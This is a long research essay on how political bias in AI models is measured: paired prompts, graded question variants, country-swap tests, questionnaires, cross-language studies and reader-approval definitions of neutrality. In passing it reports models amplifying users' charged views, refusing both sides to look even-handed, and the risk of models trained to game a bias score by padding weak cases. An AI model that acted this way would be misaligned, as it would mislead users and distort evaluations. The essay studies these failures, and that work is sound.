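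Anthropic also weights all topics equally, though it says an ideal test might weight them by how much the public cares about each. Each topic has nine pairs, so a model that was fair in every pair on 149 topics but one-sided in all nine on abortion would score 99.3%.

### OpenAI's five versions of each question

OpenAI's test has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics: charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and charged conservative. OpenAI took the topics from the main US party platforms and cultural issues such as parenting. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal version includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

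OpenAI's grader, a version of GPT-5, scores each reply separately, from 0 to 1, for the five kinds of bias in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI then checks whether the scores change with the slant of the question. Scoring replies separately catches a fault that a paired comparison can miss. A model that eagerly agreed with every user, liberal or conservative, would treat both sides equally and could pass Anthropic's main measure, but it would do badly on OpenAI's test for amplifying what users say.

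OpenAI found little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount on charged ones. The worst scores for its older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. When the model showed bias, it usually gave political opinions as its own, covered one side more fully, or amplified the user's charged language. It rarely refused a question or dismissed the user's view.

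OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate its standard of objectivity, and even these did not score zero. The company plausibly attributes this to a strict rubric, but it makes a score of 0.1 hard to interpret without knowing how the reference answers scored. Beard would not have been surprised that a strict reader could find some slant even in text by writers who knew the rules and had time to revise.

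Charged liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did, in every model family OpenAI examined. One explanation is that the models learned from more left-leaning text and repeat it more readily. Another is that the paired questions aren't equivalent. The charged liberal question about the border is why the government pays for enforcement while children die, and the charged conservative one is why it doesn't send the army. These questions make different claims, so a model could reasonably accept more of one than of the other. The milder versions don't match either. The liberal one is why conservatives oppose immigrants from the south, while the conservative one is about the biggest costs of "an open US border", which assumes that the border is open. The models' lean and the questions' wording probably both contributed to OpenAI's result, and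 the published averages can't separate their effects.

### One reply in ten thousand

OpenAI then applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all replies, including those about recipes, computer code and homework, showed signs of political bias. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare.

Judging how often *political* replies are biased requires knowing how many replies are political. OpenAI doesn't give that number, but Anthropic has published a similar figure for Claude. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that 5.75% of US conversations on its consumer service touch on politics, public policy or social issues. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share on Election Day at about 10%.

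If 5.75% of ChatGPT's replies were also political, then 0.01% of all replies would be about 0.17% of the political ones, or one in 575, which is still low. But most conversations in Anthropic's political category are probably not very contentious, since it includes help with government services. If only one reply in a thousand dealt with a question on which partisans disagree, up to 10% of those replies could be biased without the overall figure exceeding 0.01%. Claude's users may also differ from ChatGPT's, and Anthropic counted conversations, not replies.

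The figure also depends on a cut-off that OpenAI doesn't give. Even the reference answers score above zero, so OpenAI must have chosen some score at which a reply starts to show "signs" of bias. A lower cut-off would have produced a larger share.

### Swapping the countries in a conflict

Both companies wrote their tests mainly for American politics. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) applied the paired design to international conflicts in *Poli-Bias*. Each scenario is set in a future year and a made-up place such as "Eastville", and one country does something to another that may break international law. The second prompt in the pair swaps the two countries and changes nothing else. The model has to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or defend the target.

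The test covered seven models that anyone can download, with 5,600 pairs of replies in total. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each pair for differences in five respects: loaded wording, the seriousness of the harm, the depth of the arguments, the legal standards, and who was to blame. Each difference could get up to 3 points, for a maximum of 15 per pair.

Any two long replies will differ a little, so the researchers needed a baseline. Half of their 32 country pairs were rivals, such as Russia and Ukraine or China and the United States. The other half were controls, either invented countries such as Estrygon and Barataria or real ones with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models treated the rivals less evenly than the controls. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B.

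In another check, the researchers reworded the opening sentence of a prompt but kept the countries the same. Even this trivial change produced substantial differences between replies. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points for rivals and 0.57 for controls. The depth of the arguments varied a great deal even when the countries were fictional, so a lopsided pair of essays like the two about the death penalty might reflect chance rather than slant. Anthropic's test has no such baseline, which makes it hard to tell how many of a model's failures come from political slant.

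For six of the seven models, framing (the use of loaded wording) increased most from the controls to the rivals. Abboud and colleagues give the example of a model that calls the same military action a "security operation" when one country carries it out and an "invasion" when another does.

Some of the unevenness came from models that wouldn't accept the scenario. Qwen3.5-122B dismissed the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the rival pairs, and the larger Qwen3.5-397B did so in 14.2%, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Both Qwen models were also especially uneven when China was involved. This could be political bias, but it could also be a judgment about plausibility, because real countries have different histories and swapping their names can make a scenario less believable. For example, a model might discuss a Russian attack on Ukraine but doubt a Ukrainian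 attack on Russia. When the researchers told the models to accept the scenario as given, the unevenness fell for both Qwen models and for a third Chinese model, MiniMax-M2.7. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate bias from plausibility or from a developer's safety rules.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score for rivals, partly because it often refused both versions of a scenario, which left the judge no difference to penalize. A model can therefore treat both sides equally without being useful, so a score for equal treatment needs to be reported with a refusal rate.

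### A small model trained on slanted articles

Anthropic published its prompts, so others can use them to study training. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained only on slanted writing could still produce even-handed text. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer new political prompts from one of four standpoints: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative or strongly conservative. They then trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on the answers without labels, a second on the answers correctly labeled by standpoint, and a third on the answers with those labels shuffled at random.

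The researchers then asked the model trained on correct labels to write under the label "UNBIASED", which was absent from its training, and tested it on Anthropic's 1,350 pairs. It treated 64.8% of them evenly, compared with 49.8% for the model trained without labels and 49.4% for the one trained with shuffled labels, so the gain didn't come merely from having extra text in the prompt. Correct labels probably let the model learn how a strong progressive, for example, writes, while the model without labels learned only how to write in general.

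The original Llama, before any of this training, scored 82.0%. Slanted training text therefore cost the model about 32 points, and the labels recovered 15 of them. For a developer who can find better training text, that is a poor bargain, but the method might help where slant is hard to remove. (The original model also refused far more often, in 8.7% of cases compared with 0.5% for the labelled version.)

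The experiment also tests cause and effect, which Ceron and colleagues' comparison of models with their training text did not. When Harris and colleagues changed the training text, the model became less even-handed. Their examples leaned in both directions, so exposing a model to partisans of both sides is apparently not enough to make it fair to both. However, they tested only one small model on deliberately extreme text, and they call the results "directional".

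### Models that grade models

All of these tests depend on a grader model, which may itself be biased. A grader is trained on much the same text as the model it grades, so it might rate a left-leaning reply as balanced. It may also give higher scores to writing that resembles its own. Anthropic uses a Claude model to grade Claude, and OpenAI uses GPT-5 to grade GPT-5. Harris and colleagues raise this problem about their own work, since one Claude model wrote their training text and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the results.

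Anthropic's main reply is that other graders gave similar results. On a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed 92% of the time about whether a pair was even-handed, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Anthropic's own grader placed Gemini and Grok ahead of Claude, which also counts in Anthropic's favour.

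The 92% figure overstates how reliably the graders agree, because most pairs are even-handed and graders will often agree by chance. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 when two graders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55 for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, which come from different companies, and 0.76 for the two Claude models.

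Anthropic acknowledges the imbalance, so it prefers the comparison with people. That comparison shows that the models are consistent, which is somewhat useful, but two graders with the same blind spot would also be consistent. The 85% figure also doesn't show whether the human graders split along party lines, which would matter more than how often they split.

Anthropic manually reviewed why GPT-5 and Claude disagreed, which was mostly about Llama 4. The two graders had the same written instructions but applied different standards of fairness. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply only said that the issue was complex and that people have different perspectives, without doing what the user had asked. It also passed some pairs in which one side got clearly better arguments and evidence. Claude failed such pairs, so Llama 4's 66% depends partly on how severely the grader treats an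 evasive answer.

Abboud and colleagues did the fullest check of a grader. Their judge, Claude, came from a company whose models they were not testing. Two people scored 50 pairs without seeing Claude's scores. On the randomly chosen half, the people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.81, and Claude agreed with them at 0.69. When the sample included pairs the researchers had picked as especially contentious, the figures fell to 0.75 and 0.50. Hiding the countries' names from Claude barely changed its scores, so they weren't simply the result of bias towards certain countries. A second judge, GLM-4.7, gave scores between 1.5 and 2.2 points higher but ranked the seven models in nearly the same order.

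That last result suggests that graders in general are fairly dependable for ranking models and comparing conditions, but much less so for measuring the absolute amount of bias. Graders also differ in how high they score when researchers use Anthropic's rubric in 16 languages. "Gemini treats opposing requests more evenly than Llama 4" is therefore a safer conclusion than "97% of Gemini's replies are even-handed". People would not necessarily do better, and it would be impractical for them to read 2,700 replies every time a company releases a model.

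### What equal treatment leaves open

A matched pair can show that a model gave two particular requests equally good help, at least in the grader's opinion. This is useful because almost anyone would call a model unfair if it wrote a stirring essay for one side and a grudging one for the other. Llama 4's result shows that this fault was still common in a leading company's model in 2025.

The result of a paired test can depend on which pair the tester chooses. "Abolish the death penalty" and "keep the death penalty" are clear opposites, but a tester could as easily have paired "the death penalty is racist" with "the death penalty deters murder". A model might handle one pair evenly and the other unevenly. Neither pairing is obviously wrong, because one side or the other actually makes each of these claims. Choosing between them is selection in Beard's sense, and it happens before the model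 has written anything. Publishing the prompts, as Anthropic has done, at least lets critics object to particular pairs.

Both replies may also leave out the same argument, such as the case for keeping the death penalty in law but suspending executions. The pair would still pass, because the grader would rate the replies as similarly helpful. If a model has learned from its training that American politics has two sides, a test made of opposing pairs will confirm that it serves both well. The white historians who agreed about Reconstruction were similarly even-handed between North and South while leaving out other views.

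Treating both sides equally can even misrepresent the evidence. In one of Anthropic's task types, the user asks what research supports a position. Suppose one user asks for research showing that capital cases cost more than life imprisonment, another asks for research showing that they cost less, and nearly all the audits find that they cost more. An honest model would give the first user a long list and tell the second there is little to find. A thoughtful grader might pass this pair because Anthropic's criteria for explanations include accuracy, but a less thoughtful one would fail it because Anthropic also looks for similar "strength of evidence" in the two replies. A developer who trained a model to raise its score could end up with one that pads the weaker case. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* mentions studies in which a focus on factual accuracy made models look biased.

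Nobody has shown how many of the 1,350 pairs have clearly stronger evidence on one side. Such pairs may be a minority, since most of the topics involve values as well as facts. Specialists could mark them so that they can be scored separately, with credit for a model that favors the better-supported side.

The developers concede several other limits. Each test prompt gets a single reply, so the tests can't detect a model that starts out fair and drifts towards the user's opinion over twenty messages. Anthropic warns that results vary between runs by more than its stated margins of error, and that "very different measures of political bias are possible". It also points out that scores depend on how closely the two replies are required to match. If both had to contain a word like "although" within their first ten words, almost no pair would pass. If they only had to be the same length, a pair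 could pass even though one reply was far more persuasive than the other. Anthropic calls its own requirement a "happy medium".

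## Comparisons across wordings, languages and developers

A matched pair tests one model on two opposing requests. Researchers have also asked the same question in different wordings, in different languages, or of different companies' models. If a model had found a neutral position on a topic, it should keep that position across wordings and languages, and other carefully built models should reach a similar one.

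### How the Political Compass produces a score

The earliest tests used questionnaires written for people. One of the most popular is the Political Compass, online since 2001, which asks how strongly people agree or disagree with 62 propositions. It converts their answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one running from left to right on economics and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

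The site does not publish its formula, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 random sets of answers and recording the scores. The formula adds up a weight for each answer. Eighteen propositions count only towards the economic coordinate, 43 count only towards the social one, and one about monopolies counts towards neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on an economic proposition moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average. If new instructions make a model do this on three economic propositions, its score can move by more than three points, enough to shift it from the moderate left to the centre.

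Studies from 2023 and 2024, including ones by Hartmann and colleagues and by Motoki and colleagues, put ChatGPT and similar models in the libertarian-left quadrant of the political compass. Many such studies relied on a few runs of a questionnaire with one wording. In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models often answered differently when the researchers paraphrased the instructions or let the models reply freely instead of making them choose an option. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado accepted that political questionnaires have their own calibration biases and that forced choices don't reflect typical use, although he had published results from such questionnaires himself.

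Debevc and colleagues measured how much these details matter. They gave the compass to eight models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families in 300 set-ups each, varying the language, the instructions, the labels on the answers and their order. A model that ignored the propositions and always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score about 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social one, so its habit would look like authoritarianism. Averaging over reversed orders removes this error but moves the same model to the exact centre, which makes it look moderate. The smallest Gemma model was close to this case, with answers that pointed left about as often as right, and libertarian about as often as authoritarian, as random answers would.

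The larger models leaned towards the libertarian left. In the largest Gemma model, about 70% of answers on each axis were in that direction. The early studies therefore seem to have been right about the direction, at least for this questionnaire, but their exact coordinates are not very reliable. Changing the language often changed a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and switching to French or German could change it as much as switching to Slovenian.

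When the researchers told the models to answer as centrists, the share of economic propositions for which the largest Gemma model chose an extreme option fell from 61% to 21%. The share of its economic answers that pointed left fell only from 71% to 64%. The instruction made the answers milder without changing their direction much. This matters to a company that wants a neutral assistant, because a reader who judged only by tone might think the lean had gone.

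A score of zero also does not represent the average voter anywhere. It depends on the propositions and weights chosen for the questionnaire in 2001, and opinion has since moved by different amounts in different countries.

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models directly about 24 issues, many of them international disputes, instead of using coordinates. They then reworded the questions, added arguments for one or both sides, or translated them. Models kept the same stance throughout in 118 of the 216 pairings of model and issue. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on only five issues and Mistral-7B on 19. Changing the language was the most effective way to change a stance, and models tended to back the country whose language was used. Asked in English, all nine favoured Greece over Turkey in the Aegean islands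 dispute.

Some of these changes are less inconsistent than they look. For example, one pair of questions asks whether the Palestinians are entitled to their land and whether the Israelis are entitled to theirs. The method counts answering yes to both as taking opposite sides, but many people would sincerely give both answers.

### Measuring a model against its own arguments

Where the centre of a questionnaire lies depends on who wrote it. *Clash of Languages*, published in November 2026, avoids this problem by having each model supply its own two extremes. It covers 11 models from nine developers in five countries, tested in 16 languages and on 14 topics, for 2,464 combinations. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it, and ten in response to neutral requests, about 74,000 passages in all.

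All the requests came from the same small set of phrases. A request for the supporting side might be "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies". The opposing request used a word such as "opposing" or "criticising" instead, and the neutral request used one such as "regarding". The neutral point is where the neutral passages fall between the two sets of arguments, and the researchers computed it separately for every combination:

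1. An embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, processed all thirty passages. Texts with similar content get similar numbers.
2. A simple statistical classifier learned from the twenty one-sided passages to estimate the probability, p, that a passage belonged to the case for.
3. The classifier then scored each neutral passage as 2p − 1. A passage with a probability of 0.5 scores 0, one with 0.7 scores +0.4, and one that looks exactly like the case against scores −1.
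4. The researchers repeated this with three embedding models, put the results on a common scale, and averaged them.

Each combination has its own classifier, so nobody has to decide whether a Thai passage is further left than an English one. Swapping the labels "for" and "against" would not change the main findings.

A drawback of the method is that a neutral point can move when the neutral text has not, because the arguments on either side changed. If a model's case against immigration is unusually mild in Greek, its neutral Greek passages will look closer to that case, even if they match its German ones word for word.

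### Language, topic, model and wording

The researchers then divided the variation in these scores by source. Most of it, 88.0%, was among the ten neutral passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic. These passages differed from each other more than the averages for different languages or models did. The other 12.0% was systematic. Language, alone or together with topic, accounted for 7.4 percentage points of that, topic alone for 3.1, and everything involving the choice of model for 1.4. Dividing these by 12.0 gives the study's headline figures of 62% for language, 26% for topic and 12% for the model.

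If anything, the comparison overstates the models' effect, since the 1.4 points include effects that depend on the model and the language together. Language explains 62% of the systematic variation between passages, but systematic variation is only about a fourteenth of the total.

The researchers attribute the 88% to the wording of the requests, because it hardly changed when they made five of the models generate text without randomness. Wording here includes genre and the aspect of the topic mentioned, so one of the ten requests might ask for a report on the economics of climate policy and another for an editorial about technology. Differences in genre and aspect explained only 6% of the variation within combinations, and the design can't isolate what caused the rest. Some of it is probably measurement error, because a classifier trained on twenty passages can place a single passage only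 roughly. With this much variation, whatever its causes, one reply is poor evidence of a model's political position.

Language did not shift the models' neutral points in a consistent direction. The table below gives the average neutral point of all 11 models on four topics, relative to each topic's average across languages. Positive numbers are closer to the case for, and negative numbers are closer to the case against.

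| Topic | Arabic | Chinese | English | French | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | +0.71 | +0.05 | +0.52 | −0.25 | −0.96 | +0.13 |
| Immigration | +0.43 | −0.32 | −0.45 | +0.47 | −0.18 | +0.24 |
| Healthcare | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.70 | +0.02 | +0.22 | +0.01 |
| Public transport | +0.06 | +0.81 | −0.23 | +0.31 | +0.18 | −0.42 |

When asked for a neutral text on immigration, models write one closer to the case for immigration in French than in English, but on democracy the English text is closer to the case in favor. The gap between Chinese and Portuguese on public transport ran in the same direction in all 11 models. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh's pattern across languages with a correlation of 0.61, or about 0.9 after correcting for sampling noise. Switching to another company's chatbot would therefore not remove most of the difference between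 languages.

*Clash of Languages* found no support for the obvious explanation that models absorb the opinions of the people who write in each language. It compared the scores with the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs, and none of 11 topics showed a reliable match. Sixteen languages are too few to rule out a modest link, but the table is not good evidence of what Arabs or the French think.

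### The same three topics in every model

The researchers also used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to grade 12,318 of the opposing pairs with an adapted version of Anthropic's rubric for paired prompts. It rated 14.5% of them uneven. In every model, gender, immigration and climate change had the most uneven pairs. Only 60% to 75% of pairs on these topics passed, compared with more than 82% on every other topic. Across all the models combined, the supporting side got better help more than eleven times as often as the opposing side. The ratio was much lower for some models, but the supporting side did better in all 11. Models also refused to argue against something nearly three times as often as they refused to argue for it.

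On those three topics, left-of-centre parties usually take the supporting side, so the result looks like a shared left lean, but the wording of the prompts complicates this. One of the researchers' five sentence patterns is "Prepare a report" followed by the side and the topic, which for gender is phrased as "gender equality". A model asked to oppose gender equality may hold back because the request reads as hostile to women, whereas hardly anyone objects to a report in favour. For climate change, the same pattern produces a request for a report "opposing climate change", which most readers would take to be an environmentalist one. The models do agree with one another, but the supporting and opposing requests may not be equivalent enough for a fair comparison.

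The total also depends on the grader. On a smaller sample, Gemini passed 85.9% of pairs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini passed 97.2%. The researchers read 12 of the disputed pairs and agreed with Gemini on 11, because one of the two replies argued with the request or changed the subject. The worst topics and the side that did better were the same with all three graders they tried.

The largest doubt about the language result concerns translation. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the phrases into 15 languages only once, so the researchers had no second version to compare. An unusually negative Japanese word for "regarding" would affect all 11 models alike and look like a property of Japanese. Automatic checks found few problems with the words for topics but flagged 94 of the 225 words that set the side, and Swahili had the most flagged phrases. The researchers partly addressed this by replacing one such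 word with a synonym in the same language and measuring how much the neutral point moved. It moved by 0.16, which is less than when they changed the language (0.28) but more than when they changed the model (0.09).

Human readers agreed with the scores only modestly. Three people rated neutral passages in English, Spanish, Greek or Russian without seeing the scores, and their ratings of individual passages correlated with the scores at 0.31 to 0.37. The ratings of two people who read the same English passages correlated with each other at 0.64. When ratings were averaged over a topic, their correlation with the scores rose to between 0.51 and 0.77. The measure is thus good enough to show that language matters for a topic, but it can't show that a particular Greek text by a particular model is slanted.

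### Where the developer matters

Other studies find clear differences between developers. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models about 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, leaving out languages that a model did not support. They used plain requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model then rated how favourably the writer of the description seemed to regard the person. Claude rated its description of Snowden as neutral. An advantage of this method is that it doesn't ask the model for an opinion, so it is closer to how people look things up.

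Descriptions differed most between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably, while the Chinese models generally described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. Western models as a group described people associated with equality, minority rights and peace relatively favourably, and models from Arab countries described them relatively unfavourably.

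Models from companies in the same country differed too. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures more than xAI's Grok did, as their reputations would suggest. Less predictably, the models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. The companies have since replaced all of these 2024 models.

Buyl and colleagues could not tell which design choices caused the differences, but a later experiment narrows the possibilities. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven small models before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They described a clash between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen showed no clear preference for or against China before this training, but afterwards its odds of choosing China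 were about 18 to 1.

The three Western models became less favourable to China and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable, so six of the seven moved in the direction one would expect from their developers' locations. If each model's direction were random, a split at least that lopsided would occur one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. The title therefore claims more than the evidence supports. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that an untrained model might also have a preference that this kind of question doesn't reveal. Still, the change in Qwen is far too large to be chance, and it happened after the model had been trained on nearly all of its text.

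The developer mattered a lot here but little in *Clash of Languages*, partly because Buyl and colleagues included Russian and Arab models and *Clash of Languages* did not. The subjects also matter, because a government has a stronger interest in how a chatbot describes its dissidents and wars than in how it describes public transport.

The measures also differ in a way that could hide a developer's influence. Measuring a model against its own arguments can reveal inconsistency across languages, but not a shift in one direction across everything it writes. Suppose a Chinese model writes a cautious case for democracy, a fierce case against it, and a neutral text halfway between them, while an American model's three texts are all much more favorable to democracy. Both models could still have a neutral point of zero.

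### Six models and 107 Swedish issues

Before Sweden's election in September 2026, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology compared models with a range of actual parties. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) collected 97 proposals from websites that match voters with parties and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, policy briefs and social media posts, and with three framings: neutral, in favour and against. Six models produced 148,302 replies in Swedish, and a seventh, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each usable reply on a scale from wholly in favour to wholly against.

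OpenAI's model gave mostly balanced answers to the neutral requests on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok gave mostly one-sided support on 50. On average, all six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party of the centre-left, but for each model the differences in distance to the eight parties could be due to chance. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents the results as good news and names Grok as the exception, particularly on migration, crime and gender.

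The proposal to introduce a third legal gender in Sweden shows how much "middle ground" depends on the comparison. Grok's texts averaged −0.46 on a scale from −2 to +2, while those of the other five models averaged +0.83. The Social Democrats, the Moderates, the Christian Democrats and the Sweden Democrats, which together won about three-quarters of the seats in parliament in 2022, all opposed the proposal completely. Grok was the outlier among the models, but it was closer than the others to the position of most of the parliament.

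The overall distances are also hard to interpret because a model that wrote balanced text on every issue would look closest to whichever party answered least emphatically, whatever that party believed. Parties' positions could be −2, −1, +1 or +2, so such a model would be one point away from a party that mildly agreed and two points away from one that strongly agreed.

The neutral framing wasn't entirely neutral either. The researchers' example is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which most people would read as asking for the case in favour. That probably explains why none of the six models mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. The framing also makes a model's apparent position depend on whether a website happened to phrase an issue as raising a tax or cutting it. The team published the results before it had finished checking the classifications against human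 coders, so small differences between the models should carry little weight.

### Asia Minor in 1922

In September 1922 the Turkish army entered Smyrna, now İzmir, and ended a war that had begun when Greek troops landed there in 1919. Fire destroyed much of the city, and hundreds of thousands of Greeks and Armenians fled the region. Greeks call these events the Asia Minor Catastrophe, while Turks remember them as the victory that secured their independence.

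Papaioannou asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 for accounts of the events of 1922 in different languages. The terms, the assignment of responsibility and the storyline varied with the language of the request. Papaioannou calls this "algorithmic mirroring" and worries that readers in each language won't notice what the models leave out. A qualitative study of two older models and one event can't establish how common the pattern is, but the results are consistent with what Alali and colleagues found when they asked about ongoing disputes.

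National histories of the war differ in similar ways. Turkish accounts tend to start with the Greek landing in 1919 and include the towns that the Greek army burned as it retreated. Greek accounts dwell on the fire and on the end of communities that had lived on that coast since antiquity. As with the two books about the Dust Bowl that Cronon compared, a historian could write either account without stating anything false. Acton wanted an account of Waterloo that would satisfy all the nations involved. Such an account of Smyrna would be at least as hard to write, because even the name used for the city suggests a side.

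Some of this variation is good translation. "The Catastrophe" is the ordinary Greek name for the war, so a Greek schoolchild who asks about it in Greek expects to see that name, and a model that avoided it would seem strange or evasive. Omissions are harder to excuse. A reader of a Turkish textbook knows that it is Turkish, but the same chatbot can give a Greek and a Turk different accounts, and neither reader has any reason to suspect that the other account exists.

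Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave models neutral descriptions of historical events together with conflicting American, British, Soviet and Chinese views of them. The models favoured some countries' views over others, and simple instructions to avoid bias had only a limited effect.

### Whose midpoint

Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved" (*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, 2026). For that reason, he and his colleagues decline to call any of the 19 models biased. They map the differences between the models without saying which, if any, is at the centre.

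A midpoint depends on the positions it lies between. A position halfway between the American parties on the death penalty would be extreme in Sweden, where no party in parliament campaigns to bring back executions. But De Bie's claim is too strong if it means that nobody can define a midpoint. The Swedish researchers could have placed a text between eight named parties, and *Clash of Languages* placed texts between two sets of arguments. Each of these midpoints is well defined, though none is uniquely neutral.

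Variation between answers can refute the claim that a model has one neutral position on immigration, since the position changes when the user switches from English to French. The variation can't show which answer is slanted. Both might be, or both might be reasonable for readers who are having different debates.

Documents can't settle whether the story should begin in 1919 or in 1922, but they can help settle questions of fact. If a chatbot told Greek readers that Turkish soldiers started the fire in Smyrna and told Turkish readers that they did not, at least one answer would be wrong, and a historian could look for evidence to determine which. With enough such errors, the historian could also check whether they mostly favoured one country, as Evans did with Irving's errors.

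Like variation, agreement between models or languages doesn't show which answers are neutral. All 11 models in *Clash of Languages* treated opposing requests about gender unevenly, and in the same direction. The researchers suggest that developers could train models to be consistent across languages, which is feasible and would at least give everyone the same account. The easiest way would probably be to bring the other languages into line with English, but English had the neutral point closest to the case against on both healthcare and immigration of the 16 languages studied.

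## Readers' ratings of political slant

Researchers can ask readers to judge a model's replies instead of relying on questionnaires or grader models. If supporters and opponents of the death penalty both call a reply fair to their view, that is some evidence of fairness, and researchers don't have to define the political centre to get it. Lord Acton had a similar idea when he wanted an account of Waterloo that would satisfy French, English, German and Dutch readers alike.

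### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes a definition in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). He considers an answer on a controversial topic neutral if the same percentage of people on each side would say it fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage is as high as possible. He calls this maximum equal approval.

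Stray first rejects two simpler standards. Accuracy isn't enough, because people can deceive each other using only true statements. Having no effect on users' politics would be a worse standard, because a model rewarded whenever a conversation left users' voting intentions unchanged might learn to hide or dispute any argument good enough to change someone's mind.

Suppose a developer has three draft replies about whether to abolish the death penalty and asks people on each side whether each draft is fair to their view.

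| Draft | Opponents of the death penalty who approve | Supporters who approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 60% |
| C | 45% | 45% |

If the two sides are equally large, A and B both average 60% approval, so a developer who looked only at averages couldn't choose between them. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, choose in two steps. First, they discard any draft if another has higher approval on one side and at least equal approval on the other. This removes C, because both sides prefer B, but keeps A, because opponents like A best. Economists call the remaining drafts the Pareto frontier. Then they pick the remaining draft with the smallest gap in approval between the sides, which is B.

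The order of the steps ensures that the rule never makes both sides worse off for the sake of equality. For example, a draft with 70% and 62% approval would eliminate B, even though B's approval is more equal. But the rule can still make one side much worse off. B would beat a draft that 85% of opponents and 59% of supporters approved, so opponents would give up 25 points for supporters to gain one.

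A third group would keep the death penalty in law but suspend executions. If B never mentions their position, perhaps only 20% of them approve of B. A draft that half of each group approved of would then be the neutral one, although both of the original groups like it less than B. So whether B is neutral depends on whether the third group counts as a side.

Stray and colleagues suggest letting the distribution of opinion decide which positions to represent. Under the method they favour, a developer who allows for *k* positions must represent any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. With two positions, a group needs half the population to be guaranteed a place, and with five it needs a fifth. Somebody still has to choose *k*. The method also represents a position because enough people hold it, regardless of how good the arguments for it are. Black Americans were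 about one in nine of the US population in 1900, so guaranteeing them a place in an account of Reconstruction would have taken nine positions. With only two, the account that white Northerners and Southerners had agreed on might have scored very well.

### Eight replies to every question

Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 20 disputed American policy questions, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each question, they took ten prompts from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly for the policy to strongly against it. Models from five companies answered each prompt in about 150 words. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also wrote one-sided replies for and against the policy, and a balanced reply that gave each side a short paragraph of equal length and ended with the trade-offs.

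The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans online. Each participant gave a position on four of the issues, read one reply about each issue without knowing which model had written it, and rated their agreement with several statements about the reply, including "I approve of this AI response". In the table below, agreement with that statement runs from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement), with 0.5 meaning neither. The last column gives the share of issues on which each reply came closest to maximum equal approval.

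| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side | Closest to the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

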